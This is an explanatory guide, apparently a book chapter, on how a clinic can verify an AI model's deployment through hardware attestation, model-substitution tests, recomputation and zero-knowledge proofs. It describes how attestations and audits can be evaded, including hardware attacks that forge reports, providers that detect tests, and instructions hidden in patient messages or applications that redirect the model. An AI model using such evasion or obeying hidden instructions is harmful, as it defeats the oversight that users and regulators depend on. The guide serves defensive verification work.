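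The clinic's software also needs to check the chip's patch level. When somebody finds a flaw in a processor, old and new firmware may both produce valid signatures, but only the new firmware is safe. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists, for each flaw, what the owners of affected processors must do to restore trust in their attestations. If the software doesn't use this list, it will accept a machine with a known flaw.

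### More than a padlock icon

The padlock in a browser shows that the connection to a website is encrypted, but not what the website does with users' data. A badge that reads "protected by a secure enclave" may provide no more assurance. If the seller's own web page checks the attestation, a dishonest seller can make the page show a green tick without a valid attestation.

The clinic needs several things before it can treat an attestation as evidence:

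- **A checker that the seller doesn't control.** The clinic's IT supplier could install one, and it must refuse to send any data when a check fails.
- **Readable source code.** Somebody independent has to have read the measured program and confirmed that it doesn't store patients' messages.
- **A reproducible build.** Anyone who compiles the published source code must get the same program, bit for bit. Ordinary compilers often insert details such as the time and the file's location, which change the hash. Without a reproducible build, the clinic can't tell whether the measured program came from the code that the reviewer read.
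- **A public log of permitted software.** The seller must publish the measurement of each version in the log before the clinic's software will accept it.

The public log, usually called a transparency log, stops the seller from secretly giving one customer a special version. As with a hash-chained log of an agent's actions, outsiders can detect changes to old entries if they keep checkpoints. They also need to compare checkpoints, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

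A log makes cheating visible but doesn't prevent it. The seller could publish a program that stores every message, and the clinic's software would accept it because the program's measurement is in the log. Protection depends on people examining new entries. If nobody does, the log is mainly useful after an incident, when an investigator can use it to establish which version was running.

Most clinics will never compile a program to compare hashes, and they don't have to. If one competent customer or researcher does it, they can warn everyone else, because the log shows that all customers received the same software. This is much more efficient than an ordinary assessment, where each reader has to judge the assessor again.

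### Attaching a test result to a later answer

The clinic cares more about the assistant's advice than about its code. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes connecting the two by running the safety test inside a TEE. Developers often don't want to hand over their model, and assessors don't want to hand over their test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. A TEE also addresses this problem by letting each side upload its secret in encrypted form to a machine that neither can look into.

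The design has three stages:

1. **Preparation (optional).** A large model may not fit in the TEE. The developer can load the full model, and the TEE compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The TEE then signs the hashes of both versions, which proves that one came from the other.
2. **Audit.** A fresh TEE starts from a published software image and attests to it. The developer and the assessor each verify this attestation. The developer then uploads the model, and the assessor uploads the test code and test data. The TEE runs the test and produces a single overall result. It signs a statement that binds together the hash of the model, the hash of the test code and data, and the result, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
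3. **Use.** Another TEE downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own. The developer loads the model again, and the TEE shuts down if its hash doesn't match. The user sends an encrypted question and gets back an answer with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

The second and third stages solve a problem with ordinary remote attestation. The processor's measurement covers the software that the machine starts with, but the model's weights are loaded later. The measured program therefore has to hash the weights and add the hash to what the processor signs. If a seller offers the clinic an attestation, the clinic should ask whether it covers the weights or only the program that loads them.

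A user can also present the final statement as evidence against the developer. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, the clinic can prove to a regulator that this answer came from the model that passed the audit. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the statement could reveal shortcomings in the audit, and that the operator of a self-driving car could use one in court to show that the model driving during an accident had been audited.

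The design proves that a particular test gave a particular result, but not that the test was adequate. Users see only the hash of the questions, so they have to trust that the assessor and the regulator agreed on questions that were hard enough. They also have to trust the assessor to disclose failed attempts. The design doesn't cover attackers who block communication, so the machine's owner could disconnect it before it publishes a bad result and then start again. The assessor would know, because it has to upload the test for each run, but a reader of the log might not.

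Compression causes another problem because the developer may audit the compressed version of a model and offer users the full one, assuming that the two behave alike. In the prototype, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since two other runs of the compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6%. The two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The clinic would still be wise to ask which version the assessor tested.

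### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran the compressed model in Amazon's enclaves, which at the time meant using ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of GPUs. They compared this with running the uncompressed model on a GPU and with two CPU set-ups that had no enclave.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on a CPU | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Plain CPU, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
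| Plain CPU, same hourly price | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

A token is a piece of text, often about four characters long. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as a plain CPU with the same number of cores, and that CPU cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU. The prototype therefore cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives only the first two ratios, so a reader could easily mistake 21.7 for the total. A letter of 300 tokens would take nearly three minutes in the enclave and about a second and a half on the GPU.

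Most of this cost came from the CPU rather than the protection. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower, and the price doubled mainly because enclaves required renting a larger machine. A GPU with its own protection avoids the expense of moving the model to a CPU.

These figures describe a 2025 prototype and are not a reliable guide to current prices. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a production system with protected GPUs might cost as little as five times as much as an unprotected one, but they did not measure this. Apple now uses such GPUs commercially, but its announcement gives no cost per request. A buyer who needs a current figure can ask the provider for quotes on the same model and GPU with the protection on and off.

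### Services in production

The most developed public example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that it would also run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Nvidia confirmed that the GPUs are its Blackwell models with confidential computing. Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) described the platform as a joint project.

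Apple has promised several of the measures that make an attestation stronger evidence than a padlock icon. It will publish every program for inspection, and its devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Through Apple's bug-bounty programme, researchers can get tools and access to live servers in a research mode. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service.

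For components that an attacker could use to steal data, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the chip or key at the start of a signature chain. An attacker who had broken Intel's attestation would still have to break another company's. Apple also assumes that the TEE may fail, so it doesn't rely on the TEE alone to keep a privileged insider out. It applies the same transparency and access rules to the software outside the protected virtual machine as to the software inside it.

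Apple's announcement remains a policy statement until outsiders have checked the servers. Apple planned to phase in the full protections on Google Cloud over a summer preview, so readers would need to check which ones were active on the date they care about.

Google has a comparable service, Private AI Compute, and Meta's Private Processing does the same for AI features in WhatsApp. SC Media reported in July that a flaw identified by research on attested TLS affects Meta's service, among other systems. The flaw received a high severity rating, and a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is adding formal verification to its standards in response.

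These are consumer services, and the clinic can't run its seller's assistant on them. Microsoft's Azure is closer to what the clinic needs. Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine. A public policy specifies the permitted versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt. Including the system prompt is valuable because the seller could otherwise change it unnoticed.

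Bicakci also cites a design for confidential inference that Anthropic has published, but a published design doesn't mean that the company attests the interface its customers normally use. A model provider that attests its ordinary interface has to document how to request a report and where to find the reference values, because customers can't verify anything without this information. If the documentation contains neither, the clinic should assume that the interface is unattested.

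Even an attested interface may not help the clinic directly. If the assistant sends patients' messages to the developer's servers, the developer's attestation goes to the seller, not to the clinic. The seller could verify it and still keep a copy of every message. The clinic would need the seller to run its own software in a TEE too, and that software would have to check the developer's attestation before forwarding any messages.

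*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways of governing AI systems while they run, including forms of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Major providers already used the technology behind fifteen of them commercially, but Ansari found these fifteen ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities. None of the twenty was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A relying party usually wants an attestation because the deployer might be dishonest, so the technology is less ready for that purpose than its commercial use suggests.

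### What a genuine attestation leaves open

If every check succeeds and nobody has broken the chip, the clinic knows which code started on the server. The attestation will still be valid if that code has a bug that puts one patient's details into another's letter.

Bicakci considers a funding agency that wants to use an AI model to help score grant proposals. The agency can't publish the model or its scoring rules, because applicants would tailor their proposals to them. Bicakci suggests that the agency produce a signed record for each application, containing a hash of the file as received, a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read, a measurement of the model and the rules, the time, and the output.

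A rejected applicant's auditor could use this record to check whether the agency had altered the application, used the wrong version of the rules or changed the score afterwards. The cleaning step gets its own hash because applicants may hide instructions to the model in invisible text, and removing them changes the document. The record would not help an applicant who believed that the model undervalued unusual research, because remote attestation, as Bicakci writes, "does not certify that the model made a good decision."

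Proving which model is running also doesn't establish what it will answer next, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, make this point about credentials for AI agents in general. They add that an attested credential for a running program "authenticates the container and not the content". An attacker could hide an instruction in a patient's message and change what the assistant does without changing any measured file.

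The program may also do things after it starts that its measurement doesn't show. It could download a new system prompt every morning or send copies of messages to a server outside the TEE. The attestation is therefore of little use unless someone reads the source code to look for such behaviour. If the program downloads instructions, it should hash them and include the hash in its reports, as the audit design does with model weights.

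An attestation can give the clinic strong evidence that the server is running the named model, if it covers the weights. It can support the promise to keep no patient data only if someone has reviewed the code and no other machine receives the messages. It can show that the server started software with an approval step, but not that a doctor read each letter or that the medical advice is safe.

### Who could break the protection

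All of this assumes that the TEE works. The most important published attacks of 2025 and 2026 fall into two groups, depending on whether the attacker needs physical access to the server.

| Attack | Who could mount it | What fell | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Someone with physical access to a server with older memory (DDR4) | Secrecy or integrity of protected memory on Intel SGX; integrity and attestation on AMD | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
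| TEE.fail (2025) | Someone with physical access to a server with current memory (DDR5) | Secrecy, including the secrecy of signing keys, and so attestation | Intel and AMD: out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Someone who controls the server's software and can visit it once, briefly | Integrity of protected memory; attestation on Intel TDX | Researchers warned Intel and AMD before publication |
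| Mior (November 2026) | Someone who controls an AMD server's hypervisor and start-up firmware | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | AMD issued firmware; the update for server makers was due in December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Someone who controls an AMD server's hypervisor | Secrecy | AMD issued an update to the processor's internal code; the update for server makers was due in November |

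The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that Battering RAM identifies the likely attackers as rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement and people who tamper with parts during manufacture or shipping. The attack let such a person compromise remote attestation and plant backdoors, according to The Hacker News (2025). However, it worked only on older memory.

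TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended this kind of attack to current servers. It recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. It also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs because, as SecurityWeek explained, that attestation relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU. A provider that points to its GPU's security features may therefore still depend on the security of an Intel or AMD CPU. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

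The TEE.fail attack only observed memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could also interfere with it. To protect very large memories, Intel and AMD gave up freshness, the guarantee that the processor is reading the latest version of its data. The processor can still check that the data is encrypted, but DDRop makes it read old data as if it were new. The parts cost $159. The researchers have published the designs, so a later attacker would need less skill than they did.

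DDRop is especially serious for relying parties because it undermines attestation. On Intel TDX, an attacker can run a virtual machine that contains any backdoor and give it the measurement of a trusted program, so the chip signs a genuine report containing a false measurement. Intel's stronger memory-protection mode prevents some of DDRop's other effects, such as reading another customer's memory, but not this one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that DDRop is the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

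*Mior* (2026) describes an attack that achieves much the same on AMD processors without anyone opening the server. According to the paper, a malicious hypervisor can read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) adds that the attack on memory worked in all 1,000 attempts, although the ETH Zurich team tested only one processor model. The team thinks two older generations may also be vulnerable. The attacker needs to control the start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card, both of which a cloud company normally controls.

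*SKYFALL* describes a narrower attack, in which privileged software can recover data from inside a protected virtual machine. In one demonstration, the researchers obtained a disk-encryption key. They had modified the test machine to make this easier, but say a real attacker could do it without the modification. The attack exposes data but doesn't forge attestations, so the clinic could still verify which program was running, but an attacker could read its patients' messages.

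A tool called TDXRay traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine uses and when. An observer may be able to infer from this what the program is doing, even without seeing the data itself. In its *TDXRay* bulletin, AMD treats such techniques as known and outside its threat model, and advises developers to write code that guards against them. The deployer's programmers are therefore partly responsible for preventing these leaks, and a reviewer of the source code should check whether they followed the advice.

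### What the vendors do and don't promise

After TEE.fail, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It had given the same answer to an earlier report of an attack by someone with access to the motherboard. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel also left its earlier position on physical attacks unchanged.

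Both companies had published these limits before the attacks, so they can fairly say that they never promised more. But a customer who hears that a TEE protects data "even from the cloud provider" will probably assume that it also protects data from the provider's technicians. De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly object that the cloud provider is the very party with access to the machine.

In its reply to Battering RAM and a related attack, Intel (2025) wrote that relying parties "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting." The clinic therefore can't judge an attestation from the chip alone, because it also has to know who controls the building the chip is in.

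How strong the attestation is as evidence can depend on who owns the servers. A seller that owns its servers controls the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and the building, which is everything the attacks in the table require. A seller that rents servers from a large cloud company normally controls none of these and would need an accomplice there. The same signed report is therefore much better evidence against an attack by the seller when the servers are rented. It is weaker evidence against an attack by the cloud company, or by a government that can compel the company.

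Each Intel SGX machine has its own attestation key, so stealing one compromises only that machine's identity. But Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that a verifier can't tell whether a report was signed with a stolen key. A dishonest seller could buy one server, extract its key in private and sign reports for software running anywhere. A verifier that accepts any genuine chip would accept those reports.

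The best defence is to accept only particular chips. A ledger like Apple's should let a verifier reject a validly signed report from a machine that isn't part of the service. Intel similarly suggests that owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. The clinic could ask its seller for a list of permitted machines and the name of the company that guards them. A list doesn't stop DDRop if someone can reach a listed machine, so physical security still matters.

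The outlook is better for software flaws, because vendors do fix them. Google reviewed a version of Intel's TDX software in 2025, and Intel has since fixed all the vulnerabilities the review found. Google still left customers to decide whether such an environment is trustworthy enough for their work. New flaws also keep appearing. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that Intel and AMD had disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities at once, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending.

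A fix doesn't protect the clinic until somebody installs it. AMD's firmware fix for Mior is dated 12 August, but customers need an update from their server's manufacturer, and AMD planned to give manufacturers the necessary files only in December. Until the update is installed, a valid attestation from an AMD server is weak evidence that the server is protected from its own operator. The clinic's contract could require the seller to install security updates within a fixed number of days, and the clinic could set its software to reject older versions after that.

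Using chips from several makers can help, depending on what the clinic wants to protect. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit separately on different TEEs, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but a single broken TEE can then leak the model and the test questions. The trade-off is usually worthwhile for a test result that everybody wants to be able to check, but it would be a poor one for patients' messages, which are safer on one well-guarded machine than on three. A relying party that won't trust any chip maker would need a mathematical proof of the computation instead.

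## Checking which model is running without trusting the hardware

The seller promised the clinic a named model, but it could answer some or all of the messages with a cheaper one without changing any document. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution. Its example is a provider that sells access to the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights but serves the version with 70 billion. A provider can also compress the advertised model, or send requests to another version when the advertised one is busy. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists other ways to save money, such as skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the early part of a long conversation, reducing reasoning effort, and reusing an old answer to a similar request.

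Documents can't prove which model is running. Many developers publish a model card describing a model's training and test results, but as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description. Remote attestation can provide that guarantee if the reader trusts the chip maker. A reader who doesn't trust the chip maker can compare the model's outputs with reference outputs, have someone repeat the computation, or ask for a mathematical proof that it was done correctly.

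### How often interfaces serve something else

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models. An endpoint is a network address where a provider offers a particular model. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. These services have probably changed since then.

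In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints failed a check of the model's identity, and three more deviated substantially from the official models. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

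The two studies don't show that substitution is becoming more common, because they cover different markets. Individuals with unclear identities ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs, while many providers of open models are established companies. The clinic's risk therefore depends on where its seller buys access. A dishonest reseller could deceive an honest seller, so the clinic should ask for the name of every company between itself and the developer.

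A difference in outputs may come from a bug rather than fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference in how the model used tools. It also describes a fault in Anthropic's own service that degraded answers for weeks before anyone noticed. A wrong dose can harm a patient whether the cause was fraud or a bug, so these checks are useful even when the clinic trusts its seller.

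### Comparing outputs with a reference

A user can run a statistical comparison without the provider's help or knowledge. The user needs access to the endpoint and to a reference, which can be a trusted copy of an open model or, for a closed model, the developer's official interface.

1. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and the reference, several times each, since replies vary.
2. The tester measures how similar the replies are within each group and between the groups.
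3. The tester calculates a distance: similarity within the endpoint's replies, plus similarity within the reference's replies, minus twice the similarity between the groups.
4. The tester shuffles all the replies into two random groups many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the endpoint probably serves something different.

For example, if the average similarity is 0.80 within each group and 0.74 between them, the distance is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.12. If both groups came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero.

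Gao and colleagues used a distance of this kind, the maximum mean discrepancy. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would miss a typical alteration nearly a quarter of the time.

A provider that substitutes the model only occasionally is much harder to detect. If it does so for a fraction q of requests, the distance above shrinks to q² times its original value. Random noise in the measurement shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so the tester needs about 1/q² times as many samples, or about 100 times as many if the provider substitutes the model for a tenth of requests.

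The provider may also recognise the test and send its prompts to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that this is easy when the prompts follow an unusual pattern. For each prompt, its method collects one reply from the endpoint and typically about 100 from a local copy of the model, then finds where the endpoint's reply ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so clustered ranks reveal a difference. Because the test needs a local copy, it works only for open models.

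Neither test identifies the substitute. To do that, a tester can use a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern of answers to selected questions that tends to distinguish one model from others. Zhang and colleagues used fingerprints in their audit, and treated a match with another model as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of it or of the operator's intent. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) adds that a fingerprint can't establish that two models have the same weights. Evidence about a model's family also doesn't show which version is running, or whether the provider sends every request to it. A fingerprint might well miss a seller's switch from one release of a model to a slightly cheaper one.

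Few clinics will run these checks themselves, but they may be able to read someone else's results. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes Stability Monitor, which repeatedly samples public endpoints and flags changes in their behaviour, and Stability Arena, a website that publishes the results. An alert is a good reason to ask whether an old test report still applies. The absence of alerts is weaker evidence, because an endpoint that has served the wrong model from the start may look stable. The monitor also can't check private endpoints or detect when an endpoint responds differently to the clinic than to other customers.

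### Repeating the computation

Someone who holds the weights can check a reply by running the model again on the same request and comparing the outputs. But the outputs often differ even when both computers run the same model. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on the same model and software, with no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different outputs.

The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps four significant digits calculates (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,000.4 down each time. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on their design and on how many requests they are handling. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

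TOPLOC, a method published in 2025, avoids this problem by comparing the model's internal values instead of its words. For each reply, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and their positions, and sends them in compact form. The verifier runs the model over the finished reply and checks whether the resulting values are close enough to the provider's. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models was too coarse to detect whether a model had been compressed.

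They also describe a more basic weakness of such methods. A provider could write the reply with a cheap model, or by hand, then run the advertised model over it and record the correct internal values. The check would pass because it shows only that the advertised model read the text, not that it wrote it.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Many services then add random noise to the scores and pick the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce the noise.

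1. The verifier runs the request and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model.
2. At each position, the verifier adds the same noise and finds the token with the highest total.
3. The verifier subtracts the total for the provider's token from that highest total. The gap is zero if the tokens match.
4. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set by testing honest machines.

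If the verifier's copy gives "daily" a total of 14.20 and the provider's word, "twice", a total of 14.17, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.03, but a gap of 5 would need another explanation. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, about the length of one letter, the method almost perfectly separated honest replies from those of a model compressed to four bits per weight. A variant that compares internal values needed only two tokens, but it can't check how the provider chose the words.

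The provider does no extra computing. The verifier needs hardware that can run the model, but processing a finished reply in one pass is often three to five times as fast per token as generating it.

Token-DiFR can't detect a change whose effect is no larger than the normal variation between machines running the model as claimed. For instance, it was poor at detecting a slightly higher randomness setting in one model when it had to allow for two types of processor. The client should choose the seed, since a provider that chooses it could try several and keep the reply it prefers.

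The greatest obstacle is access. Song points out that a customer of a closed model never has the weights, the full text the model received and the seed. Someone else would have to do the checking and would see the patients' messages. With an open model, the clinic's IT supplier could send invented messages with the randomness turned off, so that no seed is needed, and compare the answers with those from its own copy. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on companies serving a small Llama model.

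### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that a reply came from particular weights without revealing the weights. It depends on a mathematical shortcut that makes checking a calculation much quicker than doing it.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a server claims that table A times table B gives table C, and each has 4,000 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes 64 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of 4,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only 48 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. The proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind, which also work when the checker can't see the tables.

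1. **Commitment.** The provider computes a fingerprint of its weights and publishes it.
2. **Conversion.** The provider replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so that each step has exactly one correct result.
3. **Recording.** The provider runs this version on the request and commits to all the intermediate values.
4. **Random checks.** A hash of those commitments determines which checks the provider must answer. The provider can't choose easy ones, because altering any value changes the hash.
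5. **Masking.** The provider mixes random numbers into its answers so that they reveal nothing about the weights.
6. **Verification.** The client's software takes the fingerprint, the request, the reply and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proving which model produced a response. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model, Llama 4 Maverick, took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of processor time for the same number of tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the initial commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.

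The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system for longer replies. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, a 2024 system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) used as a baseline.

| System | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024, measured in 2026) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
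| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion in use per token | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 processor | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor | 19 seconds on one processor core | No |

Proving that a particular model produced an answer still takes far more computing than producing the answer. FlashProve's overhead was about 72 times the normal processor time, and 94 times under the heaviest load its developers tested. Sable's was 41 to 50 times. Speed depends heavily on the method and the hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which used another proof system on ordinary processors, reports taking 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019.

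### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve's figures count all the tokens the model processed, but by default the proof checks only one token of output, according to Solberg. An optional setting checks every token in a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof will still pass as a proof of the shorter reply. Solberg is describing a competitor, but a buyer can check these points in the documentation. Sable covers every token, the sampling and the point where the reply stops. However, it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so it suits only open models.

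**The whole-number model.** The proof applies to the converted model, which differs slightly from the one companies normally serve. The most likely next token differed between FlashProve's converted model and the ordinary one at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable, the figure was 13.7%. The loss of accuracy may be small, since two other models that Sable converted scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But a provider has to serve the converted model, or it will sometimes be unable to prove an honest reply.

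Song's design, FlashProve-Next, avoids conversion by checking random samples of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. By default it takes 105 samples in each of three groups, which is enough to catch a provider when at least half of the work is bad, even if the provider retries an extremely large number of times. At this setting, a provider could still skip or falsify just under half of the work on every reply and pass. Lowering the limit on bad work to 10% raises the total from 315 samples to 2,073 and makes proving about 6.6 times as demanding. The prototype took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and part of the argument that the fast version hides the weights is unfinished.

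*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives up more certainty for speed. The provider commits to the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a few that the checker picks at random and can verify in about 12 milliseconds. But the method assumes that different models leave distinguishable traces, and each proof reveals some of the weights.

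A proof links a reply to a fingerprint, but someone still has to link that fingerprint to the advertised model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a proof of inference may establish only that some private weights produce the output, and a dishonest provider could choose weights that require almost no computation. If the model is open, anyone can download the weights and recompute a fingerprint like Sable's. If it is closed, an assessor could run its safety tests on the provider's service and demand a proof with each answer. If the clinic's proofs then have the same fingerprint, its replies come from the model the assessor tested, even if the seller gives it a different name.

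Anthropic's team proved the main security properties of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. A slow verifier written in Lean agreed with the fast one on every test proof, so a clinic's IT supplier could use the slow verifier to recheck a disputed reply.

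A proof also doesn't stop the provider from reading or keeping the patient's message, which a TEE is designed to prevent. The proof covers the exact text the model received. If the seller adds hidden instructions to each message, the proof won't match unless the seller discloses them or uses a design like Song's, which commits to them secretly.

### What the clinic could do with a proof

A proof can pass from the developer to the seller to the clinic and still be valid, unlike an attestation sent only to the seller's server. The clinic can then compare the letter it received with the reply in the proof to see whether the seller changed anything.

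The clinic can ask for proofs for a random sample of messages instead of all of them. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. At that length, proofs for all 50,000 of the clinic's messages in a year would cost $3,200, and proofs for a random 500 would cost $32. If the seller had used another model for 1% of replies, the chance that all 500 would pass is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The clinic has to choose the 500 after it receives the replies, so that the seller can't use the right model only for those. No mainstream provider is known to offer this as a standard service, so for now a large buyer might negotiate for it.

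### Choosing a method

Without the deployer's help, a user can run statistical tests, check fingerprints, or recompute an open model's answers with the randomness turned off. The result is the user's own measurement, or an assessment if someone else did the testing. The other methods need the deployer to supply a seed, a record of internal values or a proof. Only these methods can produce a verifiable attestation, because the deployer commits to a checkable statement about a particular reply. A seed or a record of internal values should come with a signature.

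| Method | Deployer's help | What the reader must hold | What the reader must trust | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison or fingerprint | None | Many replies, and a reference model or its replies | That the reference is genuine and the provider doesn't recognise the test | Occasional substitution; small changes |
| Public monitoring | None | The published results | Whoever runs the monitor | A wrong model from the start; special treatment of one customer |
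| Recomputation of the words (Token-DiFR) | None for open models without randomness; otherwise the seed | The weights, the full request and the reply | The trusted copy and the threshold | Changes smaller than the variation between honest machines |
| Recomputation of internal values (TOPLOC) | A record for each reply | The weights, the full request, the reply and the record | The trusted copy and the threshold | Text that another model wrote; with TOPLOC, compression |
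| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment and a proof for each reply | The fingerprint, the full request, the reply and the proof | The cryptography, the checking software and whoever linked the fingerprint to the model | Any part of the reply that the proof doesn't cover; misuse of the data |

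## Combining the evidence and keeping it current

With proof of which model wrote a letter, the clinic can answer only one of its questions. To decide whether to buy, it has to combine several kinds of evidence about different properties, including properties that no attestation can establish. After the purchase, it has to notice when that evidence stops applying.

### Which evidence reaches which property

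| Property | Strongest available evidence | What the reader must still trust | Can an attestation reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | A hardware attestation that covers the weights, or a zero-knowledge proof for each reply | The chip maker or the cryptography, and whoever linked the fingerprint to the named model | Yes |
| Data retention | An assessor's review of the code, plus an attestation from every machine that receives the data | The reviewer, the chip maker and the list of machines | Partly: it shows which code started, but not where copies went |
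| Human approval | Approvals matched to a delivery log that the agent doesn't write, plus tests of whether approvers catch planted errors | Whoever keeps the records, and that approvers are as careful on other days | Partly: it shows that the software has an approval step, but not that anyone read the letter |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | An independent assessor's adversarial tests of the deployed version, plus records of real use | That the testers tried the right requests, and that the system behaves the same outside tests | Only that a named filter ran, or that a particular test gave a particular result |
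| Absence of hidden aims | The developer's argument, an outside review of it, and audits that try to uncover such aims | That the audits would find a hidden aim if there were one | No |

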